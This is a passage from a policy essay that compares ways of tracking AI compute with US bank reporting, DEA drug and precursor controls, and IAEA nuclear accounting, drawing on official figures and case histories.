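About 335,000 firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN. In the year to September 2025 they filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Another 1.8 million reports came from Americans with foreign accounts. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts suspicious activity reports in calendar 2025 at 4.105 million, a record and 8% more than the year before. The three-month difference in dates can hardly explain the gap between the two totals, so the two sources presumably count filings differently.

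Inflation has increased the number of cash reports. GAO calculates that the $10,000 limit of 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in those years.

There is no equally good figure for suspicious activity reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that over 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used bank reports of some kind in investigations, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) concluded that the Justice Department's statistics on their use needed improvement. The best recent numbers come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one bank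 report in 88.6% of the cases they opened. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report, though the IRS quotes their chief as calling bank data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

Both sides can read too much into these figures. In FinCEN's breakdown, the 11.7% covers every type of bank report, and suspicious activity reports started about 10.4% of investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that argues the reports are becoming less valuable, attributes the whole 11.7% to suspicious activity reports. The 88.6% is just as easy to misread, since a suspect's name can appear in a report that made no difference to the case. At the FBI, bank reports were linked to 47.6% of active organised-crime drug investigations but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

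Agencies searched the database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and they need no warrant to do so. Through FinCEN, investigators can also send the names of suspected launderers and terrorists to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which must check whether they have dealt with those suspects. This looks like a better use of a bank's records than filing forms that nobody opens. In fiscal 2025, investigators asked about 6,883 people and firms and received 64,259 positive answers, an average of more than nine per name.

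Compliance adds modestly to banks' costs. In a sample of 11 banks, GAO found that it took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the three largest in 2018. On average, verifying identities made up 29% of the compliance cost and reporting 28%.

Failing to comply can cost far more. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and paid American authorities a total of about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that for six years its software had not monitored 92% of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, the firm's second penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

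A bank can face large penalties for failing to file a report but almost never for filing an unnecessary one, so it files when in doubt. This probably explains some of the growth in the number of reports. The TD Bank case also shows a weakness of leaving monitoring to firms, because the government did not see what the bank's software skipped until it investigated the bank.

### How the rules spread to other countries

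Launderers can move money to whichever country has the weakest checks. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in Paris to deal with this, and the next year it issued 40 recommendations, including customer checks and reports of suspicion. The recommendations are not a treaty, but members review one another's compliance. A team of officials from several countries studies a country's laws, visits for about two weeks to interview regulators, police and banks, and publishes ratings.

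The Task Force then puts pressure on countries with serious gaps by placing them on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. It asks its members to take countermeasures against those with the worst gaps, such as North Korea and Iran. Banks elsewhere become wary of customers in a listed country. In 2021 two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

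An earlier blacklist worked fairly quickly. The Task Force listed 15 countries and territories in 2000 and eight more in 2001, and by October 2006 all 23 had changed their rules enough to be removed. Russia, which was listed in 2000, passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the Task Force in 2003. The Task Force suspended it in 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China joined in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed themselves to the recommendations, directly or through regional bodies.

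The United States can also act alone, because banks everywhere need dollars. FinCEN can bar American banks from dealing with a foreign institution, and in 2025 it used such powers against three Mexican financial firms and the Huione Group in Cambodia.

Countries share much less information than they collect. Each has a financial intelligence unit, an office like FinCEN that receives the reports, and since 1995 many of these units have exchanged information through the Egmont Group, which now has 182 members. China's unit was not a member when the Task Force reviewed the country in 2019. FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units in fiscal 2025 and sent 539, compared with its 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. A foreign unit can get answers about particular people but can't search the American database.

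The United States once got bulk access to foreign payment records, at first by subpoena and later by agreement. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages between thousands of them around the world. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed large sets of these messages. SWIFT could hardly refuse, since it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. American newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006, and the Belgian privacy authority then found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

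SWIFT rearranged its network so that, from the end of 2009, messages within Europe stayed on European servers, and the US Treasury needed the EU's consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a second that July, after negotiators added safeguards. The Treasury may search the data only for counter-terrorism purposes. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each request is narrow enough, and EU overseers at the Treasury can block searches.

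The close allies took almost nine years to reach a lasting agreement, and for most of that time the United States already had the data because a computer that held it was on US soil. The same kind of leverage would help a government monitor AI chips in its own country, but not those in a rival's data centre.

### How much criminal money the system stops

By the usual estimates, governments intercept a tiny share of criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime combined earlier studies and estimated that crime generated about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2009, of which criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion. It compared this with what governments reported seizing or freezing and concluded that they had intercepted less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol compared recovered money with similar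 estimates and concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost banks and other firms over a hundred times what governments recover. Europol's estimates for the EU from 2010 to 2014 were higher, with 2.2% of criminal proceeds frozen or seized and 1.1% finally confiscated.

These percentages divide a poorly recorded number by a guess, since nobody can audit the world's drug sales and frauds, and the UN's total depends on older estimates that are no more reliable. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody can properly evaluate the system without better data. Seizures are also an imperfect measure of success. They leave out criminals who went to prison with their money still hidden and those who gave up because laundering had become too risky, but they include cash that police found without a bank's help.

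Even so, only an enormous error would change the general picture. If the UN's 0.2% were too low by a factor of 25, the authorities would still be intercepting only 5%. FinCEN does not aim for anything close to full coverage. In its April 2026 proposal, it accepts that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

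The system works much better when a victim complains. Under a FinCEN programme for stolen funds, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in fiscal 2025, and FinCEN's partners froze half of it because the reports identified which transfers to look for. A secret training run may have no victim to report it, at least until the model is in use.

### Cuts since 2025

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them, and FinCEN began collecting the information in 2024. In March 2025 the agency exempted all American companies, which cut the number that had to report from more than 32 million to about 20,000, according to Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025). FinCEN made the change permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what American owners had already filed.

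The register had hardly begun to work. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that six agencies had access in a pilot, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low, and three agencies later left the pilot. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a foreign owner may now be able to avoid reporting by setting up an American company. Banks must still ask their company customers who owns them.

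The bank programmes may change next. According to FinCEN (2026), the existing rules contain no standard for whether a programme is effective. Its April proposal would have banks concentrate on the most serious threats and on higher-risk customers. Under a matching proposal from the Federal Reserve, examiners would pursue "significant or systemic" failures rather than technical ones. Morrison Foerster still listed both as proposals in late October. FinCEN says deregulation has saved $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*.

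FinCEN has also dropped several plans to collect more information. In October 2026 it withdrew two proposals on cryptocurrency, one of which would have made banks identify people who were not their customers, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*. In November it dropped a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes reported in *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

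In parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border, money-transfer firms must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. In November FinCEN proposed a rule stating expressly that banks may ask about the immigration and employment status of a company's owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns banks that a later government may question why they collected this information and whether it went to immigration enforcement.

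The ownership register went from 32 million companies to almost none in about 15 months, which shows that monitoring powers can shrink as well as grow. The immigration proposal, however, is evidence that governments may put old powers to new uses. A foreign government relying on an American register of AI chips would also face the risk that Washington could abolish it just as quickly as the ownership register.

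### Banks and compute on the five measures

| Measure | US bank reporting |
| --- | --- |
| People and firms watched | Very many: everyone with an account, and many who only handle cash |
| What the state learns | A lot: names, sums, dates and the bank's reasons for suspicion |
| Work left to firms | Nearly all: they identify, monitor, judge, report and sometimes refuse |
| States taking part | Almost all, including rivals, but each mainly polices its own banks |
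| Miss rate it can tolerate | Very high: most criminal money gets through |

A government that wanted similar reports on compute would have a much smaller job. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, whereas 335,000 firms and others file bank reports. Chips are also easier to count than money, which can pass through several countries in an afternoon. Officials could read every report, because so few models are currently trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

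A compute law would have to keep its threshold up to date. Inflation gradually turned the bank reporting rule from one about unusually large sums into one about ordinary business, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed FLOP threshold would also come to cover ordinary use. The law would also need to ban structuring, which means splitting up activity to stay below the threshold, and require that one customer's use be added up across different accounts and providers.

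The cash report is a much better template for compute than the suspicious activity report because it requires only a measurement and a name, not a judgement about what is suspicious. Bank analysts know what fraud and drug money look like because police and courts have dealt with thousands of cases. There is no comparable record of dangerous training runs, and an honest run may look exactly like a dangerous one from outside. A cloud company could notice a customer who hides behind shell companies or stays just below a threshold, but these are signs of evasion and reveal little about the model. If experienced banks raise 25 alerts for every report they file, cloud companies with no agreed signs to look for would probably do worse.

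Cloud companies also aren't used to reporting on their customers. Banks have had half a century to build compliance departments, and TD Bank still left most of its transactions unmonitored. Cloud companies currently have to check much less about their customers than banks do. They may also have closer ties to them. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which rents their chips. A provider that has invested in a customer has a reason not to report that customer, or to warn it when it does.

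## How controlled drugs and their ingredients are tracked

Drug regulators track physical goods, so their work is more like counting AI chips than a bank's monitoring is. The United States tracks addictive medicines from the factory to the pharmacy. Nearly every country has also agreed to monitor trade in precursors, which are chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be used to make illegal drugs. American officials had a record of almost every opioid pill companies shipped during the prescription epidemic, but for years they did little with it. The main difficulty with precursors is that illegal drug makers can switch to a chemical nobody has restricted yet.

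### From factory to pharmacy

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II contains medicines with a high risk of addiction, such as the painkiller oxycodone, and Xanax is in Schedule IV. Anyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Registrants may supply them only to one another or to patients. Officials call this a closed system, and call it diversion when a drug leaves through theft, fraud or a corrupt doctor.

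Controls on oxycodone start before anyone makes a pill. Each year the Food and Drug Administration estimates how much the country will need, and the DEA sets a national production quota for each drug in Schedules I and II. The DEA divides the total among the factories that make the raw ingredient and gives separate quotas to the firms that turn it into tablets. Its order for 2026, *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), also assesses the country's needs for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, cold remedies that are also ingredients of methamphetamine.

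A registration can allow a company to handle a substance for only one purpose. In January 2026, Siemens Healthcare Diagnostics applied to make ecgonine, a chemical relative of cocaine, for use in some of its own products. The Federal Register published the application for comment, with a note that the registration would allow no other activity with ecgonine.

Manufacturers and distributors report their stocks, purchases and sales to a DEA database called ARCOS. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019) reports that about 1,100 firms were doing so at the time. These firms must also watch for suspicious orders, which the regulations define as those that are unusual in size or frequency or that differ substantially from the normal pattern. A firm that spots one must report it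 to the DEA and refuse to fill it.

Federal records follow controlled drugs only as far as the pharmacy. States keep their own databases of which doctor prescribed what to which patient, and Alexander was referring to these when he said that every doctor in a state can look up a Xanax prescription. DEA agents can't search them freely. In 2019, some states required a subpoena and others a search warrant, while Vermont gave law enforcement no access. The federal government therefore tracks the drugs, while the states hold the sensitive information about people. A compute regulator could copy this division by counting chips centrally and leaving customer records with the cloud companies.

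### Two million registrants

The drug system covers far more people than a register of AI chips would. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) reports that the DEA had over 1.9 million registered practitioners in April 2025 and fewer than 700 investigators to oversee them, or one for every 2,700. The audit estimates that the number of registrants grows by 3%, or about 66,000, a year, which implies roughly 2.2 million registrants of all kinds. Registrants' fees fund the programme. A practitioner pays $888 for three years, and fees from all registrants brought in over $1.8 billion from 2022 to 2024.

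The DEA has too many registrants to look closely at most of them. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, its computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without staff review. The DEA objected to the auditors' term "auto-approved" and said the online form has several built-in controls. The auditors replied that they had taken the term from the DEA's own documents.

The auditors also checked 300 practitioners and found that 297 had an active state licence. Eight had arrests or probation on their state records. The DEA's rules required it to refer all eight to a supervisor or investigator, but it had referred only two. In February 2026 the DEA reviewed the other six and found no misconduct involving controlled drugs. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate a national rate, but it doesn't suggest that many registered practitioners are criminals.

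For years the DEA scheduled no routine checks of practitioners and relied on complaints and tips. Its plan for fiscal 2026 includes some routine checks for the first time since the auditors raised the issue. The DEA monitors manufacturers and distributors, of which there were about 1,400 in August 2017, much more closely. It inspects them before they can register and on a schedule afterwards. A chip regulator's task would be more like supervising those 1,400 firms than the 1.9 million practitioners.

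Registration also works only if people register for what they actually do. In a case described in the Federal Register in February 2026, the DEA alleged that a Colorado practitioner without a pharmacy registration had filled about 4,244 prescriptions from his own clinic over more than two years.

### What ARCOS recorded

ARCOS worked technically. The Associated Press' *Released Data Shows Spread of 76 Billion Opioid Pills* gives its totals for oxycodone and hydrocodone, two common prescription opioids. Companies shipped 8.4 billion pills to commercial pharmacies in 2006 and 12.6 billion in 2012, a 50% increase. The total from 2006 through 2012 was 76 billion, or about 35 pills a year for every person in the country. Prescription opioids contributed to more than 100,000 deaths over the same period.

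The database could trace the pills from the manufacturer through the distributor to a particular pharmacy, according to KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. The public learned this only in 2019, after the Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper fought in court for about a year to get the records. A later release raised the count to more than 100 billion doses by the end of 2014, according to KFF Health News' *What Does An Opioid Crisis Look Like?* (2020).

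The DEA had also approved the increase in production. It held the oxycodone quota below what Purdue Pharma, the maker of the oxycodone brand OxyContin, asked for in 2002, but then let it rise from 34,482 kilograms that year to 153,750 in 2013. The first large cut, of about a quarter, came in 2017. By then opioid overdoses were killing 15 in every 100,000 people a year, up from nearly 3 in 2000.

Not all of those deaths resulted from pills that ARCOS had counted. Heroin deaths rose sharply from about 2010, and illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, followed. Neither drug passes through the closed system. A presidential commission reported the hypothesis that some users switched to these drugs because prescription pills had become scarcer and more expensive. If so, cutting the supply of pills before so many people were addicted would have done more good and less harm.

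### Why the records did not help

In the opioid case, the government had the ARCOS data and ignored it. The same is only partly true of reports of suspicious orders, because the DEA never brought most of those reports together.

ARCOS was slow and incomplete. Some firms reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA could wait a year for a complete picture. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that the database omitted as many as nine opioid compounds, as well as orders for sedatives such as Xanax, which people often take with opioids. But a year's delay can't explain the failure to react to a trend that lasted a decade, and the DEA already knew the quotas because it had set them.

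A delay like that would matter much more for AI. The example run of 10^26 FLOP took 96 days on 30,000 chips, so a developer could finish three such runs in a row before a regulator with the same delay as ARCOS read about the first.

Records of suspicious orders were in a worse state. In 2008 the DEA set up a central database for them, but the regulations told firms to send their reports to local DEA offices, and no one copied those reports into the database, so it held reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 firms that had to file. All eight had broken the rules earlier and had agreed in settlements to report to headquarters. When the inspectors asked local offices for the remaining reports, staff could not find them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke", and local staff had no access to it until 2017.

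Drug distributors didn't have to say why they found an order suspicious, and each applied its own standard. McKesson, one of the largest, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013. According to the Justice Department, it reported 16 of them as suspicious. Distributors had little fear of being penalised for missing a suspicious order, and reporting a pharmacy meant losing a sale. Banks do fear such penalties, so they file too many reports.

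The DEA was also slow when it did know of a problem. After 2013, it rarely used its strongest tool, an order that suspends a registration immediately. A 2016 law, which critics blamed on drug industry lobbying, made these orders harder to obtain, but their number had already fallen sharply by then. In the ordinary procedure, the head of the DEA took an average of ten months to decide a case after a judge's recommendation, and the registrant could usually keep trading in the meantime. A doctor who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day.

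In a 2015 case, investigators had pictures and text messages showing that a California doctor was trading opioids for sex with three addicted patients. They asked the DEA's lawyers for an immediate suspension, but the lawyers said the file lacked the prescriptions and patient records they would need. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor went to prison for 30 months. Better shipment data would not have helped, because the delay came from a dispute inside the agency over how much proof it needed.

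The DEA also has two conflicting duties, to prevent diversion and to make sure that patients get enough medicine. In the early 2000s it told congressional auditors that it struggled to set a quota that did both. An AI regulator would be under similar pressure. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would put all companies under a common ceiling on computing power and let the permitted capabilities of AI rise gradually. Companies and their customers would ask for a higher ceiling every year, and most of them would have good reasons. Similar requests more than quadrupled the oxycodone quota in eleven years.

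### Who paid

For a long time the penalties were small. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 for failing to report suspicious orders and $150 million in 2017 for doing it again. The second penalty was less than a day's sales for the company, whose revenue was then nearly $200 billion a year.

States, counties and cities did much better in court. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors completed a $26 billion settlement, and CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay about $14 billion. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family. Including smaller settlements, the total exceeds $50 billion.

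ARCOS records were important evidence in these lawsuits. The regulator had barely used them, but they became valuable once others with their own reasons to read them, such as lawyers and journalists, got access. This is a reason to let someone besides the regulator see compute records, at least after a delay. However, lawsuits compensate for harm that has already happened. The prospect of paying billions may make a cloud company more careful, but it does little to reassure people whose main fear is a single irreversible disaster.

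In October 2018, Congress wrote a definition of suspicious orders into law and required a central database. It also required the DEA to tell distributors how much of each opioid a pharmacy buys from all its suppliers combined. Until then, a distributor could see only its own sales, so a pharmacy could spread its orders over several firms without looking unusual to any of them. A cloud company would likewise see only its own rentals to a customer that rents chips from five providers.

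### Watching the ingredients

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking extended control from drugs to precursors, the chemicals used to make them. Article 12 requires countries to monitor international trade in listed chemicals, to cooperate with industry and one another, and to allow for seizures. The convention's parties are 191 states and the European Union, according to a slide presentation by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body in Vienna that oversees the drug treaties. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) describes the main tool, an online system for pre-export notices.

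Before a listed chemical leaves the country, the exporting government enters the planned shipment in the system. The importing government can then check whether the buyer exists and is allowed to have the chemical. Many countries also publish how much of certain precursors they legitimately need in a year, so an order far above that figure stands out. If something is wrong, the importing government objects, and the exporter can stop the shipment. Governments have sent about 500,000 notices since 2006, and recipients have opened 85% of them.

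In March 2025 a notice of this kind led officials to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor. According to UN News' *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal* (2026), traffickers could have made between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses from it. The UN had added the chemical to its list only in 2024, so a year earlier the same shipment would have needed no notice under the treaty. The system handled over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025.

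Most of the chemicals that drug makers use are still not on the list. Governments also share reports of seizures and suspicious shipments through the board, and INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic* (2025) counts 147 chemicals in more than 500 such incidents over a year. Fewer than 15% of these chemicals were under international control. Chemists working for traffickers get around the law by making "designer precursors", which are closely related to a listed chemical and usually have no legitimate use. They also disguise a listed chemical by attaching an extra group of atoms that they can easily remove later.

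Regulators have tried to catch up in two ways. In 2024 the UN listed two whole families of related chemicals, 16 substances in all, so that chemists could not simply switch to another member of the same family. Since 2022 governments have also been able to send voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals, though they had sent only about 2,400 by July 2025. The European Union continues to add substances as they appear, but its latest additions left illicit drug makers more than a year to look for other chemicals. EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, reports that it assessed nine more precursors in 2025 and that controls on them apply from 18 September 2026.

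### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

The best evidence on how much it helps to cut off a drug's ingredients comes from methamphetamine in the United States. A 1988 law made the country the first major chemical producer with compulsory controls on precursors. The law covered bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but exempted over-the-counter tablets and capsules, so traffickers bought tablets. A history by the U.S. Department of Justice says that Congress added the exemption under strong pressure from the companies that sold these products.

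In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares the market before and after the shutdown.

| | Change after mid-1995 |
| --- | --- |
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% |
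| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Property and violent crime | No clear evidence of a substantial fall |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within 18 months. Because purity recovered more slowly than price, buyers paid the old price for a weaker drug for part of that time.

The shortage hit the whole country, so the study has no comparison group, and something else could have changed in the same months. But price, purity and hospital admissions come from different records, and all three changed abruptly in the direction expected from a shortage. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce all these changes and then fade.

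Producers recovered because they found other ingredients and suppliers. The Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s* describes traffickers switching to substitute precursors and diverting shipments from distributors at home and abroad, even though the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments were cooperating closely with the DEA. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* reports that, in response to later controls in the United States and Mexico, some Americans began making small, low-quality batches in plastic bottles, while large producers in Mexico adopted a process that needs no pseudoephedrine. By 2010 most methamphetamine in the United States came from that process.

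The controls did reduce production inside the United States, which fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, but this had little effect on users. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%.

An AI chip is much harder to replace than pseudoephedrine. A chemist can change a recipe in months, but China has spent years and a lot of money trying to replace Nvidia's chips. Huawei's output in 2026 should still be less than 4% of Nvidia's. A cut in chip supply would therefore probably last much longer than the 1995 cut did.

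AI chips already have a close counterpart to the designer precursor. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in October 2022, it defined the restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that fell just outside the definition. This was lawful, as making an unlisted chemical often is. The United States changed the definition a year later.

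### Washington and Beijing on fentanyl

The pre-export system includes rival countries, but it does not show how they behave when one needs something from another. The United States has needed China's help with fentanyl for years, because Chinese companies supplied first the drug and then its ingredients.

On 1 May 2019, after long American pressure, China controlled all variants of fentanyl as a class. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States largely stopped. Chinese sellers turned to precursors and sent them mostly to Mexico, where traffickers made the drug.

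On 5 August 2022 China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, along with climate talks and several military contacts, in retaliation for the visit to Taiwan of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The suspension lasted 15 months, until Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to resume cooperation on drugs. In return, the United States lifted trade restrictions it had imposed in 2020 on a Chinese police forensics institute over the treatment of Uyghurs. A joint working group on drugs met in Beijing in January 2024.

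China restricted three fentanyl precursors from September 2024 and two more from July 2025. The 1988 UN convention already required these controls, because the UN had listed the first three chemicals in 2022 and the other two in 2024. China was more than a year late in each case.

Donald Trump tried a harsher method, putting a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in February 2025 and doubling it in March. When he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed that the tariff would go back to 10% and China would do more about precursors. On 10 November China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff does not authorise tariffs, so Trump lost the tariff he had used to get the deal.

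It is hard to tell how much any of this reduced deaths, because many other things affect overdoses, including treatment and the wider availability of drugs that reverse them. UN News reports a 27% fall in overdoses from synthetic drugs in the United States, but the control board considers it too early to say whether the decline will last.

Rivals can cooperate on monitoring, even during a trade war. But China policed its own companies throughout. It did not give American inspectors free access to its chemical plants, so the United States had to judge China's performance from intelligence, seizures and drug prices. This is similar to how bank regulators cooperate, and it falls well short of what Plan A would need.

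The 2022 suspension is an even worse sign for an AI agreement. China treated its help as a favour that it could withdraw over an unrelated dispute about Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. If compute monitoring depended on the same sort of goodwill, it could stop during a crisis, when each side would most want to know what the other was doing. Treaty bodies seem more durable, since China remained a party to the 1988 convention while the bilateral talks were suspended.

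### Are chip factories easier to regulate than pill factories?

On the five measures, the two drug systems compare like this:

| Measure | US controlled drugs | International precursor control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and firms watched | Very many: about 2.2 million registrants, and patients in the state databases | Fairly few: firms that trade in listed chemicals |
| What the state learns | Wholesale shipments of the most tightly controlled drugs; states also learn who takes them | Chemical, quantity, seller and buyer |
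| Work left to firms | A lot: keep records, report sales, refuse suspicious orders | Moderate: declare exports and know the customer |
| States taking part | One | Almost all, including rivals, but each polices its own firms |
| Miss rate it can tolerate | High: it can reduce abuse without stopping every diversion | Very high: most of the chemicals in use are not listed |

As far as counting goes, Alexander is right that a few big chip factories are easier to regulate than Xanax factories. Nobody can make a leading AI chip in a plastic bottle, as people can with some drugs. Pills are gone once patients swallow them, but chips last, so an inspector who miscounts the chips in a data centre can count them again the next year.

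His comparison with Xanax understates how strict Plan A is. Xanax is in Schedule IV, so it has no production quota, and in 2019 ARCOS did not cover orders for it. Plan A would cap computing power and register every chip, which is closer to how oxycodone is treated. The $14 price of a month's Xanax is therefore weak evidence of what these stricter rules would cost.

The opioid case also gives a reason to doubt that an industry is easier to control when a few big companies dominate it. Three manufacturers made about 85% of the pills between 2006 and 2014, and six companies distributed three-quarters of them. Regulators knew who these companies were, but the companies still didn't comply, and the penalties in those years were too small to make them. An industry can also get an exemption written into the law, as the makers of cold tablets did in 1988. Nvidia is far larger and richer than any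 of these firms, and governments want its chips for themselves.

A chip regulator would have a much shorter list to monitor than the DEA, which has one investigator for every 2,700 practitioners. With as many investigators as the DEA, it could station one at each of the 86 large data-centre sites that Epoch AI tracks and still have more than 600 left. Some of those would have to read the reports and have the authority to act on them within days. The DEA lacked such staff.

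## How nuclear, radioactive and toxic materials are accounted for

Under drug control, each country polices its own firms, while nuclear safeguards use international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent organisation within the UN system, sends inspectors into countries to check how much uranium and plutonium they hold. The treaty against chemical weapons also provides for foreign inspectors, who can visit private factories. Both are precedents for international inspection, but a country can defeat either kind of inspection if it stops cooperating.

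### What countries declare to the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep their nuclear weapons because they exploded nuclear devices before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire any and must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. The five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. This weakens the nuclear precedent for AI, because the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, are exempt from the compulsory inspections.

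A country under full safeguards keeps an account of the nuclear material at each plant and reports imports, shipments and losses to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the plant's records with those reports, then check the material by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for a laboratory. Between visits, cameras watch the places where the plant stores or moves material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

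The IAEA's safeguards operation is fairly small. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). By its own count, it did such work at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million for verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The verification budget comes to a little under €60,000 per field verification, including analysis at headquarters. It would buy only about 5,000 H100 chips at Alexander's price of $40,000 each.

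Even so, the agency is short of money. Governments froze its budget for 2026 at the 2025 level, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. They are also slow to pay. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's dues.

### A material balance

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines one as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. How often inspectors visit depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon components. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly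 enriched uranium within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter.

From time to time a plant stops to measure everything it holds, and inspectors check the result against the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here is an invented example for one year at a plant that handles plutonium as powders and liquids:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
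| --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 400 |
| Receipts | + 1,000 |
| Shipments | − 950 |
| Stock according to the books | 450 |
| Closing stock as measured | 442 |
| Material unaccounted for | 8 |

The missing 8 kg is exactly one significant quantity, but that doesn't mean anyone took it. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 1% for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. For the 1,000 kg that passed through this plant, that is a standard deviation of 10 kg. Even if nobody stole any plutonium, the books would be off by 8 kg or more, in either direction, in about two years out of five.

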